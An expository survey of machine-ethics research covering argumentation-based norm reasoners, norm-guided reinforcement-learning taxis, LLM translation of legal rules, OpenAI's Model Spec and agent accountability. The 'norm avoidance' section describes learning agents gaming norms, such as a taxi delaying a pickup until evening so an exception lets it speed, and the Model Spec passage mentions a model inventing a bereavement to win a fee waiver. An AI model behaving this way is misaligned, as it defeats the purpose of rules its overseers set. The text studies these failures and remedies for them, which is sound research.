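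An avatar could make a claim, ask another for its reasons, give its own, concede or retract. In the smart home, the law's avatar might claim that the house should call the police. If the family's avatar asked why, the law's avatar would have to cite n7 and n8 or retract the claim. The family's avatar could then concede, question one of those reasons or argue for the opposite conclusion. An explanation would list which avatars convinced their opponents and which attacks the opponents retracted as a result.

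Pardo and colleagues leave the protocol to future work. It will have to specify what the house does if neither avatar concedes, which seems likely when a parent's authority conflicts with a criminal statute. Yu and colleagues list dialogue as the last of six layers of conflict, and the fifth is to suspend the decision until more information emerges. The house could wait to find out whether the marijuana is medicinal, but the speaker could not reasonably wait when many lives are at risk.

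Giving the avatars more control also brings back the problem of omissions. The household's avatar could keep *report* out of the debate. If the rest of the speaker example stayed the same, the speaker would then report nothing while complying with the law and the GDPR. This would respect the household's preference for privacy, but the authorities would not learn of the threat.

The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes a project, funded from 2025 to 2028, to build the Dialogue Jiminy. The researchers also plan a language interface that turns stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules and the finished dialogue into a plain explanation. According to the university's *Organization* page, they will build demonstrators of both versions and evaluate them in case studies on autonomous cars and food recommendations. In April 2026, the project's *Publications* page listed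 only the 2023 article on the autonomous version.

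## Learning agents supervised by arguments

The Jiminy adviser works out what a machine ought to do, on the assumption that the machine can do it. A machine can also learn its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Nobody writes down what such a learner will do at a junction, so there is no obvious place to insert a rule. Alcaraz puts the arguments into the training instead. Programs that encode the stakeholders' norms judge the result of each action, and the learner learns by trial which actions break a norm.

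The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes a in s and makes the best choices afterwards. When it has taken a, received the reward r and arrived in state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, α sets the size of each correction, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Over many trials, the reward for reaching a goal raises the estimates for the early steps that led there. Penalties spread backwards in the same way, so an agent can learn to avoid an action that is harmless now but forces it to break a rule ten steps later.

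### Two predecessors

Alcaraz had earlier worked on AJAR, a framework that uses argument graphs to judge a learner's conduct. The thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* traces AJAR to an internship project of his, alongside a version that used logic rules. AJAR has one judge for each moral value. Each judge's graph contains arguments that the last action served the value, arguments that it harmed the value, and neutral arguments that only attack others. The judge computes the grounded extension and can, for example, return the share of favourable arguments among those that take a side. AJAR then combines all the judges' scores and the task reward into one number.

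Merging the task reward with the judgments allows a large enough task reward to outweigh any judgment. Alcaraz accepts such trade-offs in ethics but not for norms, which agents normally have to obey.

Norm-guided reinforcement learning treats avoiding norm violations as a separate objective from the learner's task. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used a theorem prover during training to decide when the learner had broken a norm and should be punished, and found that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. Alcaraz considers the method's handling of conflicts between norms too limited, and replaces the prover with a judge adapted from the Jiminy adviser. He calls the result π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a learned policy.

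### The judge in the training loop

After each action, the environment sends the new state to the judge and the task reward to the learner. The judge takes the norms one at a time. It translates the state into facts, such as "on the road", and each stakeholder's avatar uses constitutive norms to turn the facts into arguments. The judge pools the arguments and attacks relevant to the norm and computes their grounded extension.

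The norm is an argument in this graph. The judge returns −1 if the norm belongs to the extension and the learner has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise. If two arguments attack each other and leave the norm undecided, a fixed ranking of the avatars can remove one of the attacks. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as not applying and returns 0.

The learner adds up the judge's signals for all the norms and keeps two sets of estimates, Q_R for reward and Q_V for violations. Unlike the Jiminy adviser, the judge evaluates only what has happened. It doesn't need to predict an action's effects, because the learner builds those predictions into Q_V over time.

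After training, the designer can remove the avatars from the machine, which saves computation and keeps the stakeholders' arguments private. An investigator can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. However, without the avatars the machine has no rules to edit. A town that wants fire engines to go ahead of ambulances can reverse one arrow in a culture, but reversing it in π-NoCCHIO has no effect until the learner trains again. An operator can still switch an existing norm on or off for the next step if the learner practised with such switches during training.

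### Speeding and stopping on the road

In Alcaraz's main example, two norms forbid a self-driving taxi from speeding and from stopping while on the road. The taxi company and the law each have an avatar. At 16:23 the taxi is standing on a city road beside an almost empty car park, with little traffic.

| Norm | Exception from the company | Reply from the law | Does the norm apply? | Does the taxi comply? | Signal |
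|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speeding | There is no traffic | Cities allow no exceptions | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No stopping on the road | The vehicle is a taxi | A parking spot is near | Yes | No | −1 |

Both graphs have the same structure as the red-light case, in which *no-call* defeats *emergency* and so restores *red*. If the car park were full, the company's exception would hold and the same stop would be legal. The company's avatar also has an argument against its own exception, namely that the taxi is off duty.

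Someone still has to define "near". In the example, a parking spot is near if the closest car park is within 40 m and has at least ten free places, so a taxi beside a car park with nine free places could stop on the road.

Suppose now that the taxi has finished training and a customer is waiting nearby. Its estimates are as follows:

| Action | Expected reward Q_R | Expected violations Q_V |
|---|---|---|
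| Stop here | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent chooses lexicographically, first keeping the actions with the best Q_V and then picking the one with the best Q_R among them. The first step leaves the two slower speeds, and the taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h. A learner that subtracted a penalty p for each violation would stop on the road unless p exceeded 40, the difference between 100 and 60. The designer would have to know the possible rewards in advance to set p high enough, and no value is high enough if rewards have no upper limit.

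The lexicographic rule has the opposite weakness, since it gives up any amount of reward to avoid the slightest risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore offers a second version with a tolerance δ, which keeps every action whose Q_V is within δ of the best. For example, if three actions have rewards of 10, 15 and 20 and expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, the strict rule picks the first. With δ = 0.3, the second also passes the filter and is chosen for its higher reward.

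The tolerance applies separately in each state, without counting past violations, so setting δ = 1 doesn't limit a taxi to one violation per journey. The graphs also don't cover the normative question of how much tolerance is right. Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli point out in *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent faces a dilemma whenever it balances norms against finishing its task, even when no two norms conflict.

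### What the taxi learned

Alcaraz tested both rules on a 10 × 10 grid with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi chooses a direction and a speed, loses a point for each slow move and half a point for each fast one, and earns 100 points for delivering a passenger. One passenger stands on the road and another waits at a parking spot, where a pick-up is legal but loses the taxi 5 points. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, but the last two have exceptions. Each learner trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop.

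| Version of the grid | Best reward without violations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: basic | 79 | The taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77 |
| B: waiting costs nothing, pick-ups earn a bonus | 140.5 | The taxi scored 140.5 with no violations |
| C: the speed limit sometimes applies despite its exception | Not given | The taxi obeyed the altered norm |
| D: a pavement cell offers a shortcut | Not given | The strict taxi kept off the pavement; the tolerant one (δ = 1) took the shortcut, with one violation and a higher reward |

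The missing two points in version A come from the taxi's clock, which advances only every five steps. The taxi can't tell exactly when its shift begins, so it takes a step back instead of picking up the passenger. In version B, violations and reward both fell at first, because the taxi learned not to collect the passenger on the road and only later discovered the one at the parking spot.

These results show that agents can learn from the graphs' signal, but not that π-NoCCHIO does better than its predecessors, because Alcaraz compared only his own two rules. He didn't test a learner without a judge or one with an ordinary penalty, so it is also unknown how much obeying the norms reduces task performance.

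A different taxi experiment gives an idea of how much supervision can reduce deliveries. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) put a learning taxi in a maze where rain can turn into a hurricane. The taxi must take its passenger to the destination, but in a hurricane it must get to safety. A supervisor works out the violations that each available action would cause and lets the taxi choose only among the actions with the fewest. Over 100 runs, the supervised taxi delivered its passenger 55% of the time, compared with 98% without supervision. Average violations per run fell from about 20 to 14. The supervised taxi always headed for safety when it had to, but it sometimes waited there until time ran out.

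Their supervisor stays active after training, so it can also answer questions. If a passenger asks to go east to a hotel and the taxi heads west, the supervisor lists the facts and duties that support each direction. It then explains the decisive ones: a hurricane counts as an emergency, an emergency requires the taxi to be somewhere safe, and safety ranks above duty to the passenger. This resembles the contrastive hints in Busy Barracks, since it includes the losing reason as well as the winning one. π-NoCCHIO's judge can explain why a stop was illegal, but the taxi's reason for choosing that stop is stored as numbers in two tables.

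Such tables also become impractical when the state is a camera image. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts a related method, normative restraining bolts, to neural networks that estimate Q. Alcaraz leaves both neural networks and formal guarantees to future work. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a version of the bolts with a formal guarantee. This version treats each norm as a separate objective, and a learner with optimal behaviour provably minimises violations over time, as long as the norms don't conflict.

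### Extracting arguments from data

A manufacturer can pay an expert to draw the judge's graphs, but a household probably can't. Alcaraz's ARIA algorithm therefore builds a graph from records of past behaviour. It needs a table in which each row describes a situation and whether a particular decision followed. The norm must already be known, and ARIA looks for the conditions under which people follow it or set it aside.

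Every pair of an attribute and a value, such as "safety = high", becomes a possible argument, and so does the decision. ARIA also adds a dummy argument that can attack the decision. A fact that attacks the dummy is then a reason for the decision. To make a prediction, ARIA deletes the arguments whose values don't hold in the case and computes the grounded extension. It predicts the decision if the decision's argument is in the extension.

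The search starts with the decision alone and changes one attack at a time. It looks for the graph with the lowest value of

h = number of wrong predictions + |R| / |A|²,

where R is the set of attacks and A the set of possible arguments. The fraction stays below 1, so accuracy always comes first and the number of attacks only breaks ties.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not provide reasons for its outputs. He trained both on 70% of each dataset, tested them on the rest and averaged ten runs. One variant of ARIA adds arguments for absent facts, and another adds support links.

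| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | With absent facts | With support links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% | – | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Irises | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Wines | 99.1% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

ARIA averages 91.5% across the six datasets and the baseline, a support vector machine, averages 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. The baseline scores only 57.8% there, which suggests that it suited those data badly. On the other five datasets, the baseline averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. ARIA comes within one percentage point of the baseline on three of these and trails it by 2.7 points on irises and 7.4 on wines. Unlike the baseline, ARIA produces a readable graph.

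A seventh dataset is more relevant to norms than those on diagnoses and flowers. It contains 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. Basic ARIA and the variant with support links both predicted 98.4% of the test choices correctly, but with different graphs. In one case, both graphs favoured sparing two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally. Basic ARIA's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same on both sides. The variant's explanation mentioned only the legal crossing, which nothing in its graph could override. The two graphs could therefore give different answers when one side has more children, and their equal accuracy gives no reason to trust one over the other.

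An attack in a learned graph records only that a fact improved the predictions, whereas an attack drawn from a legal text could be justified by citing the text. If drivers in the data often speed on empty roads, ARIA will learn "no traffic" as an exception to the speed limit, whether or not the law contains one. Alcaraz makes a similar objection to an earlier method that infers obligations from behaviour, noting that people who take the lift to the tenth floor aren't obeying a norm.

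A learned graph also misses rare exceptions. A statute can give a police officer's signal priority before any officer has given one, but ARIA needs examples, and it stops searching in a direction when a new attack doesn't change the predictions. ARIA also can't yet separate groups with different views of a norm if the data mix them. Alcaraz wrote the graphs for the taxi experiments by hand and has not trained a taxi with a learned graph.

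Corrections from a person could restore some of the missing authority. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a learner that receives feedback from a "moral judge" whenever it acts on the wrong reason. In its example, an agent on a bridge learns to prioritize rescuing people from the water over not pushing others off the bridge. The judge can later reverse that priority with a single correction. The learner's priorities then come from someone entitled to set them, although that person has to notice each mistake.

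### Making an exception come true

The taxi in version B scored the maximum without a violation, partly by delaying its pick-up until evening and then driving fast. This was allowed because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and lateness suspends the speed limit. The taxi did not lie or leave out a fact, as the speedboats could, because it had made the exception apply.

In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) describe *norm avoidance*, in which an agent follows the wording of a norm but evades its purpose. People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some reportedly adopted dogs so they could go out for walks.

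An agent can use an exception without being guilty of avoidance. The thesis gives two excuses for not complying with a suspended norm. Either something outside the agent suspended the norm and no compliant route to the goal exists, or the agent suspended it while legitimately pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise. Under the definition as printed, the agent's behaviour is avoidance if either excuse is missing, but the thesis's examples make sense only if both must be missing.

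To apply this in training, Alcaraz adds an estimate Q_D, which falls below zero when an action is likely to lead to the suspension of a norm. The agent is responsible for suspending norm n if it takes action a in state s although another action x was available with

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n).

The simplest remedy, Lex, adds a step to the choice rule. The agent first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms it is responsible for suspending, and only then maximises reward. Lex-C adds two more steps before reward. The first favours reaching goals, and the second favours complying even with norms that something else has suspended. Lex-O also excuses an agent that suspended a norm on the way to another permitted goal.

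Alcaraz tested these rules in six small deterministic environments and compared them with a policy that only maximises reward. "Yes" means the agent behaved as he thinks it should.

| Situation | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked, and the only way round is the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The road is blocked, but a longer legal route exists | No | No | Yes | Yes |
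| A home takes too little shared energy so that it may buy more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the home leaves the energy for its neighbours | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram waits for extra passengers so that it may speed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram waits at a busy stop, where serving more people is a goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex-O's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alcaraz built the six situations from the same distinctions as the rules. He also leaves out the most relevant comparison, a norm-guided learner that minimises violations and then maximises reward. Such a learner would presumably fail in the third and fifth situations, where avoidance increases reward and breaks no norm. He does not report testing the remedies on the taxi that waited for evening.

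The two energy cases also show that the designer's choice of goals affects which behaviour counts as acceptable. In both, the home takes less than its share and later buys more, but this counts as acceptable only in the second case, because there the designer listed helping neighbours as a goal. If the designer listed more goals, more behaviour would count as acceptable.

The definition also covers only exceptions. It would miss a taxi that escapes the ban on stopping "on the road" by pulling onto a verge, because the taxi uses no exception. Alcaraz points out another gap, which is that two agents could each suspend the norm that restricts the other. Each would then have the first of the two excuses, because an outside cause suspended its own norm.

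## Language models: rules as text and rules as formal arguments

In nearly all the systems described so far, a person had to write the tests and specify the attacks between arguments. This is slow work. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal figures suggesting that an experienced encoder gets through four or five pages of law a day. Language models offer two ways to avoid this manual work. A model can read the rules as prose and apply them with its own judgement, or it can translate them into formal rules for a separate reasoner to draw conclusions from.

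### A rulebook in prose

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a long public document, the Model Spec, and trains them to follow it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

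OpenAI's Model Spec is written in prose but has a formal structure. As *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Users cannot override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Defaults are weaker, so a user who asks the model for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI's order is fixed, with the company above developers and developers above users, whereas the Jiminy adviser's ranking of the sources of norms depends on the context.

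Within a level, the model has to interpret instructions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the new version, in which a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without checking.

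The user never wrote an exception for cupcakes. In a culture, somebody would have had to add an argument for school events, with a verifier, and another for the office party. A model that understands why the user gave the instruction can work out both cases. This is the main reason to write rules in prose, and OpenAI gives it when comparing the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. Attention to purpose might also help against norm avoidance, as when Alcaraz's taxi waited until evening so that it could speed.

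The Spec also limits how far the model may go in inferring what a user wants but hasn't said. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage that criticises both literal obedience and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. In another of Clubic's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In a culture, the verifier for "I am bereaved" would return False and block the same lie every time, whereas the model would avoid it only if it had learned to be honest.

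OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version, and a model can behave correctly in training for reasons that make it behave wrongly elsewhere. According to thezvi, the October version moved the guidance on side effects from the highest authority level to one that users can override. In a culture, such a change would take effect at once.

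Compliance is also harder to measure. OpenAI has an automated grader compare a model's response with the Spec and judge whether it complies. When researchers found that the scoring guides disagreed with human labels, the mistake could lie in the guide, the grader's reading of it or the human label. No calculation settles which is wrong, whereas applying F from ∅ determines what belongs to a grounded extension. Examples in the Spec narrow the possible readings, but thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

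### A prosecutor, a defender and a solver

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, took the second route with Chinese criminal law. Their system, L4M, first has a language model rewrite each article of the criminal code to fit one template:

scope(n, a, α, κ) → applies(n, a, α, κ, p).

If actor a does act α under conditions κ, and this falls within the scope of norm n, then n applies with penalty p. An article's scope has two layers. An *article guard* tests whether the article is relevant, for example whether the act involves drugs and the actor is criminally liable. *Clause guards* then test details such as the quantity, and each has its own sentencing range.

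One case concerns a repeat offender who sold 2 g of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug. Two language models read the same account of the facts, one instructed to maximise conviction and the other to maximise acquittal. Both cited Article 347 on drug trafficking. The "prosecutor" added Article 65 on repeat offenders, and the "attorney" added Article 67 on confessions. A neutral third model turned both sides' facts and articles into constraints for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold together.

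Z3 kept all three articles. It then tried the sentencing clauses of Article 347, starting with the most severe. The first requires a large quantity or severe circumstances, the second 10 to 50 g of methamphetamine, and the third a serious circumstance. None of these fitted, but the fourth did, and it allows up to three years. A "judge" model wrote a verdict of two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had imposed 14 months and 11,000 yuan. Both sentences satisfy the clause, so the formal rule could not have been used to decide which was right.

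The two advocates submit their material separately instead of debating as players in a dialogue game do, and the solver checks whether it is consistent. If it isn't, Z3 returns a minimal set of statements that contradict one another (an unsat core), and the system tells the advocate responsible to revise or drop them. After three failed rounds, a human lawyer can step in. L4M encodes some priorities between rules as constraints, but where these don't resolve a contradiction, a language model chooses what to give up, whereas in a culture the arrows determine this.

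### How well it judged

Chen and colleagues drew a random sample from 11,200 criminal cases from a public Chinese dataset and compared L4M's output with the courts' judgments. They also made 3,622 altered cases by inserting facts that should trigger particular articles. The baselines were seven language models and variants, some specialised in law. F1 in the table combines the share of cited articles that are correct with the share of correct articles that the system cites. General provisions cover matters such as repeat offending and confession, and specific provisions define individual crimes.

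| Measure | L4M | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions, F1 | 0.35 | 0.24 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Specific provisions, F1 | 0.75 | 0.70 (GPT-4o) |
| Average sentencing error, system finds the articles | 17.3 months | 16.0 months (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Average sentencing error, correct articles supplied | 12.1 months | 14.9 months (DeepSeek V3) |
| Sentences that are consistent and within the legal range | 94.1% | 94.0% (o4-mini) |
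| Relevant articles found after a change in the facts | 56.3% | 55.9% (DeepSeek V3) |

L4M was clearly better at choosing articles. On sentencing, it led only when the researchers supplied the correct articles. When each system had to find them itself, Claude 4 Sonnet, without a solver, did better. Chen and colleagues claim that L4M beat the next-best competitor by 4.1 months on sentencing and 3 percentage points on legal range, but those are its leads over Claude 4 Sonnet. DeepSeek V3 came closer on sentencing, and o4-mini nearly tied with L4M on legal range. L4M's lead on altered facts is also negligible.

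Even with L4M's better scores, about 69% of the general provisions it cited were wrong, and it missed 60% of those that applied. This is a serious weakness for encoding regulations, because general provisions change the outcome of other rules, much as exceptions do.

Chen and colleagues credit the solver with much of the improvement because removing it raised the sentencing error from 17.3 to 25.3 months. However, all three scores for the version without the solver match those of a baseline, GPT-4o with access to the statutes. If the two are the same system, the comparison also removed the two advocates and changed the underlying model, so it cannot show how much the solver alone contributed.

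L4M ran on GPT-4o and o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. A stronger model would presumably extract facts better, but a solver would still accept a consistent translation of the wrong rule. Chen and colleagues note that mistakes about actors or conditions carry through the pipeline. They leave case law and open-textured norms to future work.

### An exception lost in translation

A short clause from an Australian telecommunications consumer code shows that a small change can reverse an outcome. Horner and colleagues had language models translate parts of the code into defeasible deontic logic, which Bhuiyan and colleagues used for overtaking. They read the clause as saying that a supplier must not close a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e).

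As a graph, this clause has one argument for the prohibition, *keep-open*, and four arguments that attack it, one for each exception. Horner and colleagues describe two mistakes that models make with such clauses. A model may join conditions with "and" where the law has "or", or it may invent a condition. One output allowed the supplier to close a complaint after informing the consumer of a resolution, or of the lack of one, though the clause mentions neither.

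In two example complaints, neither Ana nor Ben has consented to closure. The supplier has complied with clause (c) in Ana's case. In Ben's case, it has complied with none of the three clauses and has told him that it will not resolve his complaint.

| Translation | What attacks *keep-open* | Ana's complaint | Ben's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Four separate exceptions | May close | Must stay open |
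| "Or" becomes "and" | One exception with four conditions | Must stay open | Must stay open |
| Invented exception | The four exceptions and *told-no-resolution* | May close | May close |

In the last row, nothing attacks *told-no-resolution*, so the grounded extension in Ben's case contains that argument and excludes *keep-open*. Fan and Toni's method gives {*told-no-resolution*} as the explanation. Ben can look up the clause, see that it contains no such exception, and ask the encoder to remove that specific node. Without it, *keep-open* has no attacker left and his complaint stays open. In the second row, the supplier can object that the graph joins the exception's four conditions with "and", whereas the clause uses "or", and ask the encoder to split the node.

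With a model that reads prose, Ben could ask for a reason and dispute it. But he would have no stored rule to correct, and he could not be sure that the stated reason had decided his case.

A missing rule is harder to find in a graph than an invented one. In another output that Horner and colleagues discuss, the model wrote all four permissions but left out the prohibition. Ben would then find no argument for keeping his complaint open and no faulty node, so he would have to compare the whole graph with the whole clause.

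Even careful reviewers can overlook a plausible mistake in a short formal rule. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on four rules that a language model had translated into code. Human reviewers accepted three incorrect translations and found the errors only while preparing the paper. One rule depended on the distance to a satellite, but the code measured distance along the ground and ignored altitude. The model dated from January 2024, and newer models translate better.

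A program can help by comparing decisions instead of wording. The complaint clause depends on four yes-or-no facts, which make 16 possible cases. The correct version allows closure in 15 of them and the "and" version in one, so the two disagree in 14. A person could check those 14 cases without knowing any logic. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) applies this idea to provisions of EU law, comparing the decisions encoded in nine language models' formalisations. If versions disagree, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous. If all the models make the same mistake, the comparison won't detect it.

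*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a check that needs only one translation. Because the translation may be wrong, a solver searches for any case in which the translated program would violate a stated requirement. For example, a consumer group could require that no supplier may close a complaint merely by rejecting it, and the solver would find Ben's case. For American tax law, *Law And Order* (2026) generates test cases with a free tax program, OpenTaxSolver, and uses the failures to repair the translation. The first method depends on somebody thinking of the requirements, and the second needs an existing program to test against, which few regulations have.

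### Finding arguments and attacks

To build a graph from ordinary text, a language model has to identify the arguments and work out which attack or support which. Its measured accuracy depends partly on how strictly it is scored. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) points out that standard tests count an argument as found only if the model marks exactly the same words as a human annotator. If the model includes one extra word, it loses credit for both the argument and its relations. Such boundary errors would rarely matter for a shared culture, unlike errors about which arguments attack or support which.

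Two studies looked at the arrows, which are the relations between arguments. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) tested models on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, which three experts had labelled as attack, support or neither. Large reasoning models with no training on the task did better on these new data than smaller models trained for it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) asked models the same question in several wordings and took a vote, which improved accuracy by 2% to 8%. This also means that a model's answer to a single question can depend on the wording.

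Developers often use a second language model to check the first one's graph. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), for example, a "creator" and a "reviewer" go through up to five rounds of revision. Its developers, Bąba and Chudziak, later tested such a reviewer in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026). They took 112 short texts with human-drawn graphs and inserted defects into copies of the graphs. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught every duplicate label and every link to a missing node, 97% of the circular chains of support, and 96% of the missing fields.

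The reviewer was less reliable with correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112, and for about 6% it gave different verdicts on identical input. An ordinary program that checks the same properties made no errors and took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for the reviewer.

The reviewer objected to 8 of the 58 correct graphs that contained exceptions (13.8%) and 3 of the 54 that did not (5.6%), so the difference could be due to chance. In one kind of objection, the reviewer mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, which is still worrying for anyone encoding regulations. In the red-light case, this mistake would make being an emergency vehicle a reason why B must give way.

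All the inserted defects were in the graph's structure. The faulty translations of the complaint clause have no missing fields or broken links, so the ordinary program would pass them. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running the program first, then a solver that computes the grounded extension and flags a graph whose main claim fails, and finally a language model, with people deciding whatever remains. They have not yet built the solver stage.

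### Rules that change in conversation

Both routes also have to handle people changing their minds. In an example from *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), Karli tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions, which adds an exception without mentioning the original rule.

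Their agent, SocialBot, works out the priorities from what each statement covers and when the person made it. It treats sharing as forbidden unless a permission allows it. A permission then fails in two situations:

- The person later states a prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.
- A prohibition applies to the act, whether stated earlier or later, and covers only part of what the permission covers.

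Karli's permission remains in force because it falls entirely within her earlier prohibition. If she later repeated "do not share my medical records", the permission would lapse. Before carrying out a plan, SocialBot checks whether the person's current norms permit it.

The program compares the statements itself, so nobody can forget to draw an arrow, as the encoder did with the rule for sick passengers. If closing a complaint were forbidden by default until some permission applied, the translation that left out the prohibition would still protect Ben. Olson and colleagues also define the opposite default, under which the supplier could close his complaint.

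SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every type of conflict between two statements. But the dialogues were artificial and concerned a single act, sharing someone's likes and dislikes. SocialBot parses sentences with hand-built rules instead of a language model, so the result doesn't show how it would handle freer speech. It also treats obligations as permissions. If Karli says that SocialBot *must* tell her children about her health, it may tell them if they ask but will not tell them unprompted.

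One of the test dialogues shows how SocialBot differs from a model that uses judgement. Plato says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates", and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer, because neither statement falls entirely within the other and so the prohibition takes precedence. Many people would take the second sentence as an exception to the first. A language model that followed the Model Spec could ask Plato which he meant, as with the chocolate fondant. SocialBot cannot ask, but Plato can trace the refusal to his first sentence. If he adds "with Socrates" to the second, the rules guarantee that SocialBot will share his taste in juice.

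## Holding an agent to account through dialogue

Plato could correct SocialBot because he had given it its rules in his own words. After a collision, the people asking questions usually did not write the rules, and they may want compensation or a change in the agent as well as an explanation. Accountability covers all of these demands by requiring the agent to answer for its conduct to another party, who can question it, judge it and demand a remedy.

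### Five requirements

*Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2019) draws on research in fields such as management, health care and public administration to list what an agent needs to take part in this practice. Raymond and colleagues cite this list and point to earlier research in which argumentation supports each item. Their claim is about argumentation in general, and X-CORE meets the list only in part.

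| Requirement | What the agent must do | Does X-CORE do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-aware | Recognise what others expect of it, including that it may have to answer questions and face a sanction | Partly: it has rules of priority, but no duty to answer afterwards |
| Answerable | Answer a particular party's questions about past decisions, within an agreed scope | Partly: it can explain a dispute from the moves |
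| Argumentative | Defend its beliefs, plans, norms and values when challenged | Partly: it argues about priority, but nobody can challenge a fact, a plan or a rule |
| Meta-cognitive | Change how it reasons as a result of the dialogue | No: a person has to edit the culture |
| Value-aware | Take into account how important different values are to the people it serves | No: a culture has priorities but no values |

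The last requirement applies only when an agent's actions affect people, as a vehicle's do. Raymond and colleagues leave ethics outside their scope. A culture that ranks ambulances above fire engines presumably reflects a view about saving lives, but the graph shows only an arrow for the ranking, not the reason for it. By contrast, *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent that scores each action on every duty, from −2 for seriously violating the duty to 2 for satisfying it to a high degree. Someone questioning that agent could find out which duty it had sacrificed.

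If X-CORE agents could revise their own rules, any revision would have to reach every agent at once, because all agents must share one culture. Adding a module to an agent would therefore not be enough. If a car reversed an arrow after an argument with an ambulance, the two would no longer have a common standard, and each might win the argument under its own.

Cranefield and colleagues define answerability formally. The parties agree on a scope, on how far back questions may reach and on a time limit for replies. If a question falls within the scope, the agent must send a valid reply before the limit. Let T be the part of the agent's stored reasoning that is relevant to the question. A valid reply consists of an answer and a set of reasons E ⊆ T such that

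T ⊨ answer, and T \ E ⊭ answer.

The stored reasoning entails the answer, but would not without the reasons given. If T entails no answer, the agent may reply that it has none.

This definition makes it harder for an agent to be selective about its reasons. Suppose a car had two reasons for braking, each sufficient alone. If it gives only one, such as the more flattering one, its reply is invalid because the other still entails the answer. But the car can always meet the definition by sending the whole of T, because nothing then remains to entail the answer. Cranefield and colleagues accept that their definition does not determine which reasons to give, and expect the two parties to work this out over a series of questions.

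The stored reasoning must include options the agent rejected and plans that failed. X-CORE's dialogue history contains only the moves the players made, so it would not show that the bus on the bridge could have raised a better objection.

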